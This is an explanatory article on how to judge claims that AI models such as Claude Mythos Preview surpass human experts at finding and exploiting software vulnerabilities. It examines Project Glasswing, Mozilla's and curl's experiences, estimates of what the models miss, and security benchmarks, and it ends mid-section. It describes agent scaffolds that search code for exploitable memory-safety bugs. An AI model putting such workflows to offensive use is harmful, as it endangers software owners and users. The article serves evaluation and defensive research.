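# Comparing AI models with skilled human security experts: how claims of surpassing humans are built and checked

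## What the claim says and the terms needed to read it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude family of AI models, announced a programme to find and fix security flaws in widely used software. The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company presented the model as evidence that AI models "can surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic limited access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Comparisons between AI models and human security experts matter because the results affect who gets to use a model and how quickly software owners have to repair their code.

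Anthropic wrote "AI models" in the plural, though its evidence came mostly from one model. It also wrote "can", which one good run out of many would satisfy. That sentence left out the top human experts, but further down the same page Anthropic described frontier models as "now becoming competitive with the best humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities". The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" in Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. His comment doesn't disprove the claim, but it is a good reason to work out what the claim would require to be true.

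### Flaws, tools and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect, such as control of a machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers when someone finds it. An N-day, or already-patched bug, is a vulnerability that has a public fix, but many machines remain open to it because their owners have not installed it.

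The difference between zero-days and N-days matters for measurement as well as defence, because a model may have read about an N-day during training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post behind the April claim, reports that when the model was asked to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to other people's published walkthroughs. A model cannot have memorised a zero-day like this, so the team relied mostly on searches for unknown bugs.

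Most of the bugs in that post are memory-safety bugs. In languages such as C and C++, the programmer has to keep a program inside the memory it owns, and a memory-safety bug lets the program read or write somewhere it should not. The standard automated way to look for these bugs is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program millions of randomly generated inputs and watches for crashes. Some memory errors do damage without a visible crash, so testers also use a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses while the program runs and confirms an error when one occurs. Because a sanitizer can confirm a bug, nobody has to trust the person or model that reported it. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason for concentrating on memory-safety bugs.

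There is no such check for logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as cases where software conflicts with the implicit rules that govern how it should work. A login page that lets in a user without a password may never access memory incorrectly, in which case no sanitizer will flag it.

An agent is a model that runs tools and reads their output in a loop until it stops. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, helper agents and checks. In the April searches, a fairly simple scaffold pointed separate copies of the model at different files and used a final copy to filter the bug reports. Elicitation means all the choices testers make to draw out a model's ability, including the prompt, the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts. Models read and write text in small chunks called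 tokens, and the token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt.

### What experts do, and why it is more than one skill

A human researcher usually starts by choosing a part of the program that handles input from strangers. She reads the code, guesses at an input the program's author did not foresee, and runs the program to test the guess. If the vendor has not published the source code, she must first work out what the program does from the compiled file, which is called reverse engineering. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali* lists reverse engineering, memory analysis, the study of protocols, fuzzing, and knowledge of modern defences as the skills that specialists combine for the hardest cases. The agents in the April searches followed much the same cycle of reading, guessing and running.

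A researcher who is good at finding flaws may be poor at exploiting them. To exploit a flaw, the researcher has to get past the defences in operating systems and browsers, often by combining several flaws. In the month before the Glasswing launch, Anthropic described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and in internal tests it almost never produced an exploit on its own. Mythos Preview did much better, but Carlini and colleagues report that it found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely and, after several thousand scans, had exploited none of them.

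Judging severity is a separate skill. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that, from the source code alone, they might have dismissed as impossible to exploit, because a standard defence should have stopped any attack. The model's working exploit showed that the defence did not apply there. Overrating severity is also common. In a follow-up of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described human checks on 1,752 reports that the model had rated high or critical. The reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, found 90.6% of the bugs real but agreed that the bug was high or critical in only 62.4% of cases. On an earlier set of 198 reports, contractors had given exactly the same rating as the model 89% of the time. Anyone who quotes a count of "high-severity vulnerabilities" should therefore say who rated them.

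### Five things a reader can ask of the claim

A claim that a model surpasses people has five parts that a reader can check: the tasks, the humans, the resources each side had, what was counted, and how far the result applies beyond the test.

"Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" covers many different tasks, which could involve a memory error in an open-source video decoder, a login bypass on a bank's website or a flaw in a chip's firmware. Even within one kind of bug, the exact task changes the result a great deal. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 old logic bugs. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, rediscovered 11 by reviewing the source code alone. When the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey, it found 20. A report could honestly give either number as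 the model's ability to find logic bugs.

The claim is vaguest about which humans the model surpasses. It is nearly trivial if the comparison is with everyone alive, since most people cannot program. It is a strong claim if the comparison is with working security researchers, and stronger still if it is with people who have spent ten years on browser engines. Anthropic named no population and no percentile. A human baseline, meaning the measured or estimated performance of people on the same task, would settle the matter. The comparisons with people in the April post are estimates. Expert penetration testers (people paid to attack their clients' systems) said that exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and judged the model "perhaps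 comparable to an elite security researcher" at finding bugs. That is a careful judgement by outsiders, but it isn't a measured score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run its own tests on the same model.

Resources are easy to overlook because usually only one side's are recorded. Anthropic can count its runs and its dollars, but nobody logged the hours that people spent reading the same code over the previous decades, or how many of those hours went to the file with the bug in it. A fair comparison would also include whether the humans had AI tools of their own. Epoch AI raises a related worry about the jump in reported vulnerabilities after the Glasswing launch. Organisations were suddenly spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same money.

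A claim may count raw reports, confirmed bugs, severe bugs or working exploits, and each count is usually smaller than the one before. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a rival company's model, reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948. The same model scored 40.3% on recall in a test on web applications. Recall is the share of the vulnerabilities present that a searcher finds, so measuring it requires a known total. No one knows the total in real software, so we cannot learn from "thousands of vulnerabilities" what the model missed. We also cannot learn how often it was wrong. Schneier and David Lie argue in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, outsiders cannot tell whether the published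 successes are typical.

Schneier and Lie also doubted that the results would extend to other kinds of software. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, they argued, and the showcased targets were famous open-source projects and major browsers. They expected the model to be weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and old banking software. They inferred this from how models learn and did not test it, and at least one later result is evidence against it. In November the industrial security company Dragos described giving an OpenAI model access to a mock power plant with almost no instructions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model found two zero-days in software that manages protective relay data. Two bugs found in one laboratory show that a model can find flaws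 in such systems, but not how it compares with an engineer who knows the equipment.

### Four readings of "surpass"

Even with all five parts fixed, "surpass" could mean that the model finds harder bugs, finds more bugs, works faster or costs less. A model can surpass experts in one of these ways but not in another. Suppose an expert and a model each search the same file-sharing program.

| Reading | Expert | Model | Who is ahead |
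|---|---|---|---|
| Harder bugs | Finds a flaw that depends on three components at once | Misses it | Expert |
| More bugs | 3 confirmed | 9 confirmed | Model |
| Faster work | 80 hours | 10 hours | Model |
| Cheaper work | $8,000 | $30,000 | Expert |

A company could truthfully announce that its model found three times as many bugs as the expert in an eighth of the time. But the expert found the one bug that mattered, for about a quarter of the model's total cost. She also cost less per bug, at roughly $2,700 against $3,300. If token prices halved, the model would become cheaper per bug without getting any better at security, though it would still cost more in total.

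Anthropic's case in April drew on all four readings. It cited bugs that had survived decades of human review as evidence of difficulty, thousands of finds as evidence of quantity, and the penetration testers' estimates as evidence of speed. On cost, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50. They added that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because they could not have known which of a thousand runs would succeed, and that all thousand together cost just under $20,000.

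People most naturally read "all but the most skilled humans" as a claim about difficulty, which is probably the reading that a bug's age supports least. A flaw can survive for decades because it is subtle or because nobody looked. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward, though it was 17 years old. Their explanation is that a model can search nearly every important file, including those a person would skip on the assumption that someone had surely checked them. That is a real advantage in coverage rather than in finding difficult flaws. Epoch AI's summary of Mozilla's experience is more useful for judging difficulty. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite researchers, but the model did not find entirely new classes of vulnerability.

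### The wording since April

Anthropic has not withdrawn the sentence, which was still on the Glasswing page after an update on 6 October 2026. In its May follow-up, Anthropic added a narrower comparison, reporting that Cloudflare, a partner that runs internet infrastructure, considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers.

For later models, the company has often used a standard other than human experts. In June it called Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have evaluated on cyber tasks", in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, and rated it only modestly above Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) contains no comparison with human experts. The December test on logic bugs ranked models against each other, with scores ranging from one bug out of 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 for Mythos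 5.2.

Anthropic published more ambitious results on 27 October. Its *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five attacks by an unreleased research model on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, which needed "little to no user interaction". These results are hard to use as evidence of how the model ranks among people. Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* objected that Anthropic had not explained how much its researchers contributed at each step, and Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* pointed out that the company had published its own results without evidence that anyone independent had repeated them.

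OpenAI makes equally confident claims about its model but judges it by different standards. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced the model as "a major leap in security research", and the scores in the press coverage compared it with the company's earlier models. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, called it "a world-class model for cyberdefense", which also compares it with other models. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its internal safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Neither test includes a comparison with human performance,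 so a model could meet the threshold while many specialists remained better than it, or outperform most of the profession without meeting it.

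## Searches for unknown bugs in real software

Anthropic based its April claim mainly on searches of real programs for previously unreported bugs. Such a test has no answer key, so a model can't pass it from memory, but nobody can score it properly.

### How the search worked

Carlini and colleagues used the same simple scaffold for all the zero-days they showcased. They put the program and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and other systems, then ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside it with Mythos Preview as the model. A one-paragraph prompt essentially asked the agent to find a security vulnerability in the program. Working alone, the agent read code until it had a guess about a possible flaw, then ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging code where that helped. At the end, it reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found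 a bug, with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it.

Hundreds of agents given the same prompt and code may find the same bug hundreds of times, so the team told each agent to focus on a different file. To save money, the team first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks passwords might get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down the list.

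Anthropic then asked a final copy of the model to confirm that each reported bug was real and interesting. This step removed bugs that were technically valid but would affect one user in a million. Anthropic sent the most severe reports to professional security contractors before telling the maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project. By May, six outside firms were doing most of this work. Anthropic said the human reviewers reproduced each bug, rated its severity again, looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report. Some maintainers asked for the raw findings instead, and Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these unreviewed.

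Carlini and colleagues described almost all the finds as made "without any human intervention", but this covers only the steps between the prompt and the bug report. People still chose the projects, built the scaffold and decided which finds to publish. Bugs can also be lost at every stage. The search may stop before it reaches a low-ranked file, or the last agent may reject a correct report, so some of the misses attributed to the model are due to the procedure. The filtering also makes the published finds look cleaner than the raw output, which is close to what Schneier and Lie complained about.

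The team searched closed-source software in much the same way, except that the model first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled file. Carlini and colleagues reported finding bugs in closed-source browsers and operating systems, but in April they could not describe any because the vendors had not released fixes. They published hashes (digital fingerprints) of some of the reports so that outsiders could later confirm that Anthropic had the reports when it published the hashes.

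### What a bug cost to find

The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each on average. They produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Carlini and colleagues also made several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library used by nearly every major video service, for roughly $10,000. Those runs revealed a 16-year-old flaw and several others that the team considered important.

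People tend to remember that the successful OpenBSD run cost at most $50, but that figure leaves out the cost of the unsuccessful runs. Someone with only $50 to spend could have bought two or three average runs. If just one run in the thousand found the bug, the chance of buying that run was about 1 in 400. Improving those odds would have required knowing which file to search and which attempt would succeed there, which is most of what the search was meant to find out.

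Dividing the total cost by the number of findings is fairer. If "several dozen" means 40, each finding cost about $500. But this average treats all findings as equally valuable, and the old flaw was the most critical one the team found in OpenBSD. A buyer who wanted only bugs that critical would have paid nearly $20,000 for one.

Even the $20,000 figure is partly a result of luck. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, a new set of a thousand runs, at the same cost, would find it only about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). This is only an illustration, since the real runs differed and most focused on other files. But one success isn't enough to estimate how often the search would succeed if someone repeated it.

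The dollar figures seem to cover only the model's runs, not the researchers' salaries or the contractors' time. Human review became the slowest part of the programme. It was easier for FFmpeg, because a sanitizer could confirm each memory error automatically, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive there.

### Whether the severity ratings held up

In the April sample of 198 reports, contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and came within one level of it 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this agreement held for the findings nobody had reviewed, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

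The agreement was weaker in the May review, where 62.4% of the reports kept their high or critical rating. Some of the shortfall came from reports that turned out not to be bugs, but even among the real bugs, only 69% kept the rating. One possible reason is selection, since a reviewer who looks only at bugs the model rated highly will see many of its overestimates and few of its underestimates. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic was also sending the most severe reports to contractors in April. The May sample deserves more weight because it is nearly nine times as large. Anthropic used it to revise its estimate, and expected about 3,900 of the 6,202 bugs that the model had rated high or critical to keep that rating after review.

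By 2 November the list had grown to 37,966 candidates. Anthropic reported on its public dashboard that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and found 94.2% valid. That rate may not apply to the rest, because the firms had seen only about a sixth of the candidates and had started with the severe ones. Anthropic counts any real bug as valid, even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The maintainers who receive the reports can better judge whether a bug matters, because they know the software and have to make the repairs.

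### Firefox: 271 bugs against 22

Mozilla has given the most detailed account from a recipient. In April, it announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the team had identified with an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 found in a search with Claude Opus 4.6.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* pointed out that the official security notice for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explained that the notice has fewer entries than bugs because Mozilla groups many internally found bugs under one CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability. Firefox 150 had three of these bundles, with 154, 55 and 107 bugs. They total 316, more than the 271 attributed to Mythos, because they also contain bugs that the security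 team found by other means.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It generally doesn't build exploits to decide on a rating. It rates a bug high if the bug produces a type of memory error that might be exploitable and ordinary browsing could trigger it. Mozilla then assumes that an attacker with enough time could use it. This rule is sensible for a team that wants to fix things quickly, but it means that the 271 bugs can't each be counted as a way to break into a browser. A single high-rated bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker also has to get through other layers of defence.

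The jump from 22 bugs with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview probably overstates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla's search methods improved too. The search with Opus 4.6 was a collaboration with Anthropic, which sent Mozilla the initial set of bugs in February. Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing system and ran many copies of the search in parallel. It credits the change in results to both better models and its own better techniques. In the new scaffold, Opus 4.6 also found what Mozilla called "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because Mythos Preview searched code from which Mozilla had just removed the bugs that Opus 4.6 had found. Separating these effects would require running both models in the same scaffold on the same version of Firefox.

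The comparison with people is even rougher. In 2025 Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month from all sources, so 271 bugs is around a year's work at that rate. In April 2026 it fixed 423, including those 271. Outside reporters found 41 (a separate count from the 41 entries in the notice), and Mozilla found the other 111 internally, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing. If "surpass" means finding more bugs, this is good evidence for the model, but it doesn't show what the outside reporters would have found with a comparable budget.

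### Mozilla's two findings

Mozilla's judgement on quality, later summarised by Epoch AI, came from engineers who have spent years studying reports from the world's best security researchers. They considered Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as those researchers because they had so far found "no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find that this model can't". They based the comparison also on not having seen the model find any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

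These two statements make more sense together, though people often quote only the one that supports their side. If the model misses no kind of bug that people can find, then it has no obvious blind spot in Firefox that a specialist could exploit. It would find as wide a range of bugs as the best people do, and a wider range than researchers who know only one or two kinds. But it could still miss individual bugs of each kind. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the latent bugs in Firefox.

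The absence of bugs beyond an elite researcher's reach counts against the most ambitious reading of "surpass", that the model finds harder bugs than any human can. But the standard is loose, because once somebody has explained a bug, it nearly always looks like something an expert could have found given enough time. One bug Mozilla published had been in the browser for 20 years, and no elite researcher is known to have reported it in that period. "Could have found" therefore sets a very high ceiling for people and is a poor guide to what they find in practice.

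Mozilla's observations suggest that the model roughly equals the best researchers in the kinds of bug it can find and works through far more code than they do. This supports Anthropic's wording about "all but the most skilled humans" fairly well, at least for finding bugs in one browser with source code available. The model's advantage over the best people would then be in quantity, speed or price. Mozilla doubts that future models will discover forms of vulnerability beyond human understanding, because engineers design Firefox in modules so that people can reason about it.

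### The partners' totals

Mozilla's records are unusually open, but for the rest of Project Glasswing the public has mostly totals. In May Anthropic said it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical.

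Anthropic reported much larger totals in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because its figures came from a survey of a limited number of partners. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that the survey covered 33 organisations and that there had been over 9,300 patches so far.

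That is about 3,900 vulnerabilities per organisation. The total is large enough that the model is probably very useful to these companies, but it is weak evidence of how the model compares with people. Each partner decided for itself what to count as a vulnerability, and outsiders can't inspect most of the list. Epoch AI's concern about how much more organisations were spending on the search also applies to the tenfold increase in speed. A team of specialists with the same mandate might also have found far more than the company usually finds.

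### What curl's maintainers found

Some recipients were less impressed. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool and library with more than twenty billion installations. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for him. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities in 176,000 lines of C. After several hours of checking, the curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about behaviour described in curl's documentation.

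Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been mainly marketing. He saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the AI tools he had already used. Those tools had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and he acknowledged that this had left fewer easy bugs for Mythos Preview to find. He also didn't know how much computing the scan had used. This was a single search of a program that its developers and several other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. It is reasonable evidence that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals on curl, but weaker evidence of how it compares with people. Stenberg did consider AI tools in general significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser.

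In November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports from a second search, run by OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans critical open-source projects. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The team considered 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

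These results are mostly compatible with the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem and five (11%) described a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too readily. He noted that curl had recently raised its own bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, which accounts for some of the difference. Anyone reading a "true positive rate" therefore needs to know whether the reviewer counted real problems or only vulnerabilities.

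*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, criticises the whole programme. Garrity counted 442 CVEs that he could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. Attackers had used two of them. He found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, while the dashboard listed 629 as patched. These numbers are fair evidence against the talk of a new era, but they are poor measures of the model's skill. The number of fixes depends on how much time maintainers have, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Reporting bugs to maintainers privately is also meant to keep attacks rare.

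### The argument from old bugs

Carlini and colleagues relied heavily on the age of the best bugs they found. They wrote that the weakness in FFmpeg had been "missed by every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code", and took this as a sign that language models differ qualitatively from earlier methods. Their implied argument is that the model must be better at finding bugs than skilled people, since it found one they had missed for years.

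OpenBSD is known for its security, and FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Carlini and colleagues point out that people have already found nearly all the trivial bugs in code like this, so those that remain tend to be difficult. Their OpenBSD bug is an example. It depends on two separate mistakes and an arithmetic overflow that makes an apparently impossible condition true, so a careful reader could easily have missed it.

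A search of old code can only find bugs that people missed, because people fix the ones they find. Even the developers of a weak tool that found a single flaw in OpenBSD could therefore claim that it found something people had missed. A balanced comparison would also need a record of the bugs that people can find and the model can't, which the search doesn't produce. Nobody knows how many bugs the model missed in OpenBSD.

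A bug's age is also weak evidence of how hard people looked for it, as the straightforward FreeBSD flaw suggested. A dozen experts may have studied the faulty lines in OpenBSD, or none may have looked at them closely since 1998. No human team has had the same assignment as the model, either. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, $20,000 would pay for 200 hours, or five weeks of an expert's time. If ten experts each spent five weeks on OpenBSD and all missed the flaw, that would be strong evidence that the model had surpassed them on this task. Without such a trial, the bug's age shows that the model found something valuable that the existing process had missed, but not whether that process lacked ability or time.

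### Estimating what the model missed

Nobody knows the total number of vulnerabilities in real software, but comparing two separate searches of the same program can give an estimate of recall. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a model and a team of experts search the same program without seeing each other's results. (All the numbers here are invented.) The model finds 60 bugs, the experts find 20, and 12 bugs appear on both lists. The model has then caught 12 of the experts' 20 bugs, or 60%. The experts have caught 12 of the model's 60, or 20%. If the model catches 60% of all bugs, just as it caught 60% of the experts' bugs, then its 60 finds are 60% of the total, and the total is 100. The general formula multiplies the two counts and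 divides by the overlap:

60 × 20 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 68 different bugs (60 + 20 − 12), so about 32 remain that neither side found. In this example, the model has three times the experts' recall, but the experts found eight bugs that it missed. An evaluator would want to examine those eight before saying that the model had surpassed the experts, because they might be the hardest bugs in the program.

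The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a bug which the experts found is no more and no less likely than any other bug to be on the model's list. Real bugs probably violate this assumption, because some are easier than others for everyone. Here is a program that would produce exactly the same counts although it contains 140 bugs:

| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | All bugs |
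|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Model finds | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Experts find | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Both find | 11 | 1 | 12 |

Within each group, the two searches are independent. For instance, the model finds 44 of the 60 easy bugs and 11 of the 15 easy bugs the experts found, which is the same rate. But both sides do much better on easy bugs, so their lists overlap more than they would if all bugs were equally hard to find. The formula still estimates a total of 100 bugs. This makes the model's recall appear to be 60% when it is really 43%, and the number of bugs left in the program appear to be 32 when it is really 72.

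The formula can also overestimate the total number of bugs. If the experts concentrate on logic bugs while the model looks mostly for memory errors, the lists will share few bugs even when both searches are good. With an overlap of 4 instead of 12, the formula would give 300 bugs and a recall of only 20% for the model. A small overlap also makes the estimate sensitive to chance and to how reviewers match reports. If a reviewer decides that two reports describe the same bug, the overlap and the estimated total both change.

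There is already some evidence that different parties are finding the same bugs. In November Anthropic decided to shorten the time it gives maintainers to fix serious bugs from 90 days to 30, starting with reports sent in 2027. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), this was partly because Anthropic no longer believes the old policy's assumption that two parties are unlikely to find the same bug independently. VulnCheck counted two findings marked as duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November. Garrity took this as a sign that others were finding the bugs first while Anthropic's reports waited, although some duplicates could be two of Anthropic's own findings with a single cause.

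Neither source gives enough information for the formula, which needs the other searchers' complete list of bugs. The number of duplicates gives only the overlap. The other searchers may also be using AI models, and models that learned from similar data may find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones. Heavy overlap would then make the remaining danger look smaller than it is.

curl gives a rough idea of how much a single search can leave behind. The May scan with Mythos Preview found one vulnerability, while Stenberg reports that the project confirmed 81 in 2026 up to November. The team had already fixed some of these before the scan, and others may have entered the code after it, so the model did not miss 80 vulnerabilities. It very likely missed quite a few, though, because a project of curl's age doesn't usually acquire dozens of new vulnerabilities in six months.

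Firefox would be a better case. Mozilla has the 271 bugs from the model and the 41 that outsiders reported for the April releases, but its published categories list each bug only once, so they don't show which bugs both found. Mozilla could get a first estimate of the model's recall on a major browser by checking how many of those 41 bugs the model had also found and asking the outsiders whether they had used AI.

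## Benchmarks of bug finding and exploitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Unlike a search for unknown bugs, it lets testers count how often each model succeeds. But most of the tasks are old puzzles or bugs that may be described in a model's training data.

Without a human reference, benchmark scores only show how models compare with each other. The main benchmarks get their human references from very different sources.

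### Puzzles timed by competing teams

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained security puzzle that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes 40 of these from four competitions for professionals. In one, a login page asks for one-time passwords, but the files expose the administrator's password and a mistake in the code lets a player skip the one-time password. An agent scores 1 if it submits the right flag and 0 otherwise. *Cybench* also splits each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the password, to give partial credit. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 46.8% on these questions but solved only 10% of the tasks without them.

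The human reference is the first solve time, the time the fastest team took in the original competition. It ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) with one attempt at each. Without the guiding questions, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. First solve time is therefore a good guide to how hard a task is for models.

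The fastest team's time on a puzzle is a poor guide to what an expert can do. If 500 teams enter a competition and the fastest solves a puzzle in 11 minutes, the typical team may have needed three hours or never solved it. The recorded time can also overstate how long the work took, because a team facing twenty puzzles may not start the hard one until the afternoon. Zhang and colleagues warn that times from different competitions are hard to compare directly. A model also gets the same credit for solving the 11-minute puzzle whether it takes two minutes or two hours. Solving a puzzle that took the fastest team 24 hours shows that a model can do something very hard, but not that it is as good as that team.

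### What AISI means by "expert-level"

AISI sorts its own CTF tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice-level tasks need less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically need more than ten years. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

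The 73% figure is an average over five runs, each with a budget of up to 50 million tokens. It could mean that the model solves about three quarters of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, which would leave clear gaps for a human specialist to fill. It could also mean that the model solves every task in about three out of four attempts, in which case anyone who can afford to run it again would have almost no gaps left.

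Mythos Preview's score of 73% on AISI's expert-level CTFs doesn't show how it compares with human experts. "Expert-level" describes the experience that a task is supposed to require, and AISI's account of the result gives no score for human experts on the same tasks. The model would be far ahead of security specialists if they solved 40% of the tasks, but well behind if they solved 95%. AISI does have human scores in other fields. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored about 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, so a model that gets 60% on either has outperformed them on that test.

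Experts also specialise, so a model can outscore every expert overall without beating the relevant expert on any task. Suppose there are ten expert-level tasks, two from each of five fields, and five experts with one field each. Every expert solves both tasks in her own field and two of the other eight, for a total of four. A model that solves seven outscores all five experts, but each task it solves was also solved by the expert in that field. The overall score might matter to a company that can hire only one person, but a company defending a browser engine should care about how the model compares with a browser specialist.

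AISI cautions that even its expert-level CTFs test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps. It also estimates how long an expert would need for each task, and uses these estimates to calculate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate.

### Reproducing known bugs

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks built from old memory-safety bugs in 188 open-source projects. All the bugs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. In the main version of the test, the agent gets a short description of the bug and the source code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the bug. The testers run this input on the program from before and after the fix. The attempt succeeds if a sanitizer reports an error only in the unfixed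 version, since an input that also crashes the fixed version has probably hit some other bug.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best score in the paper, 22.0% on a random sample of 300 tasks. The description helps a lot, since an older model, GPT-4.1, reproduced about 9% of the bugs with it and 3.5% without it. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests more steps, with 920 tasks in which an agent has to find a bug, trigger it and write the fix. Half of its codebases have more than 600,000 lines.

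Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. They use it to show that the work is hard for people, and it is good evidence of that. But those experts weren't attempting CyberGym's tasks, and nobody knows how many of the 1,507 bugs an expert would reproduce given five hours for each, so the 22% can't be compared with a human success rate.

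### Tasks priced by bug bounties

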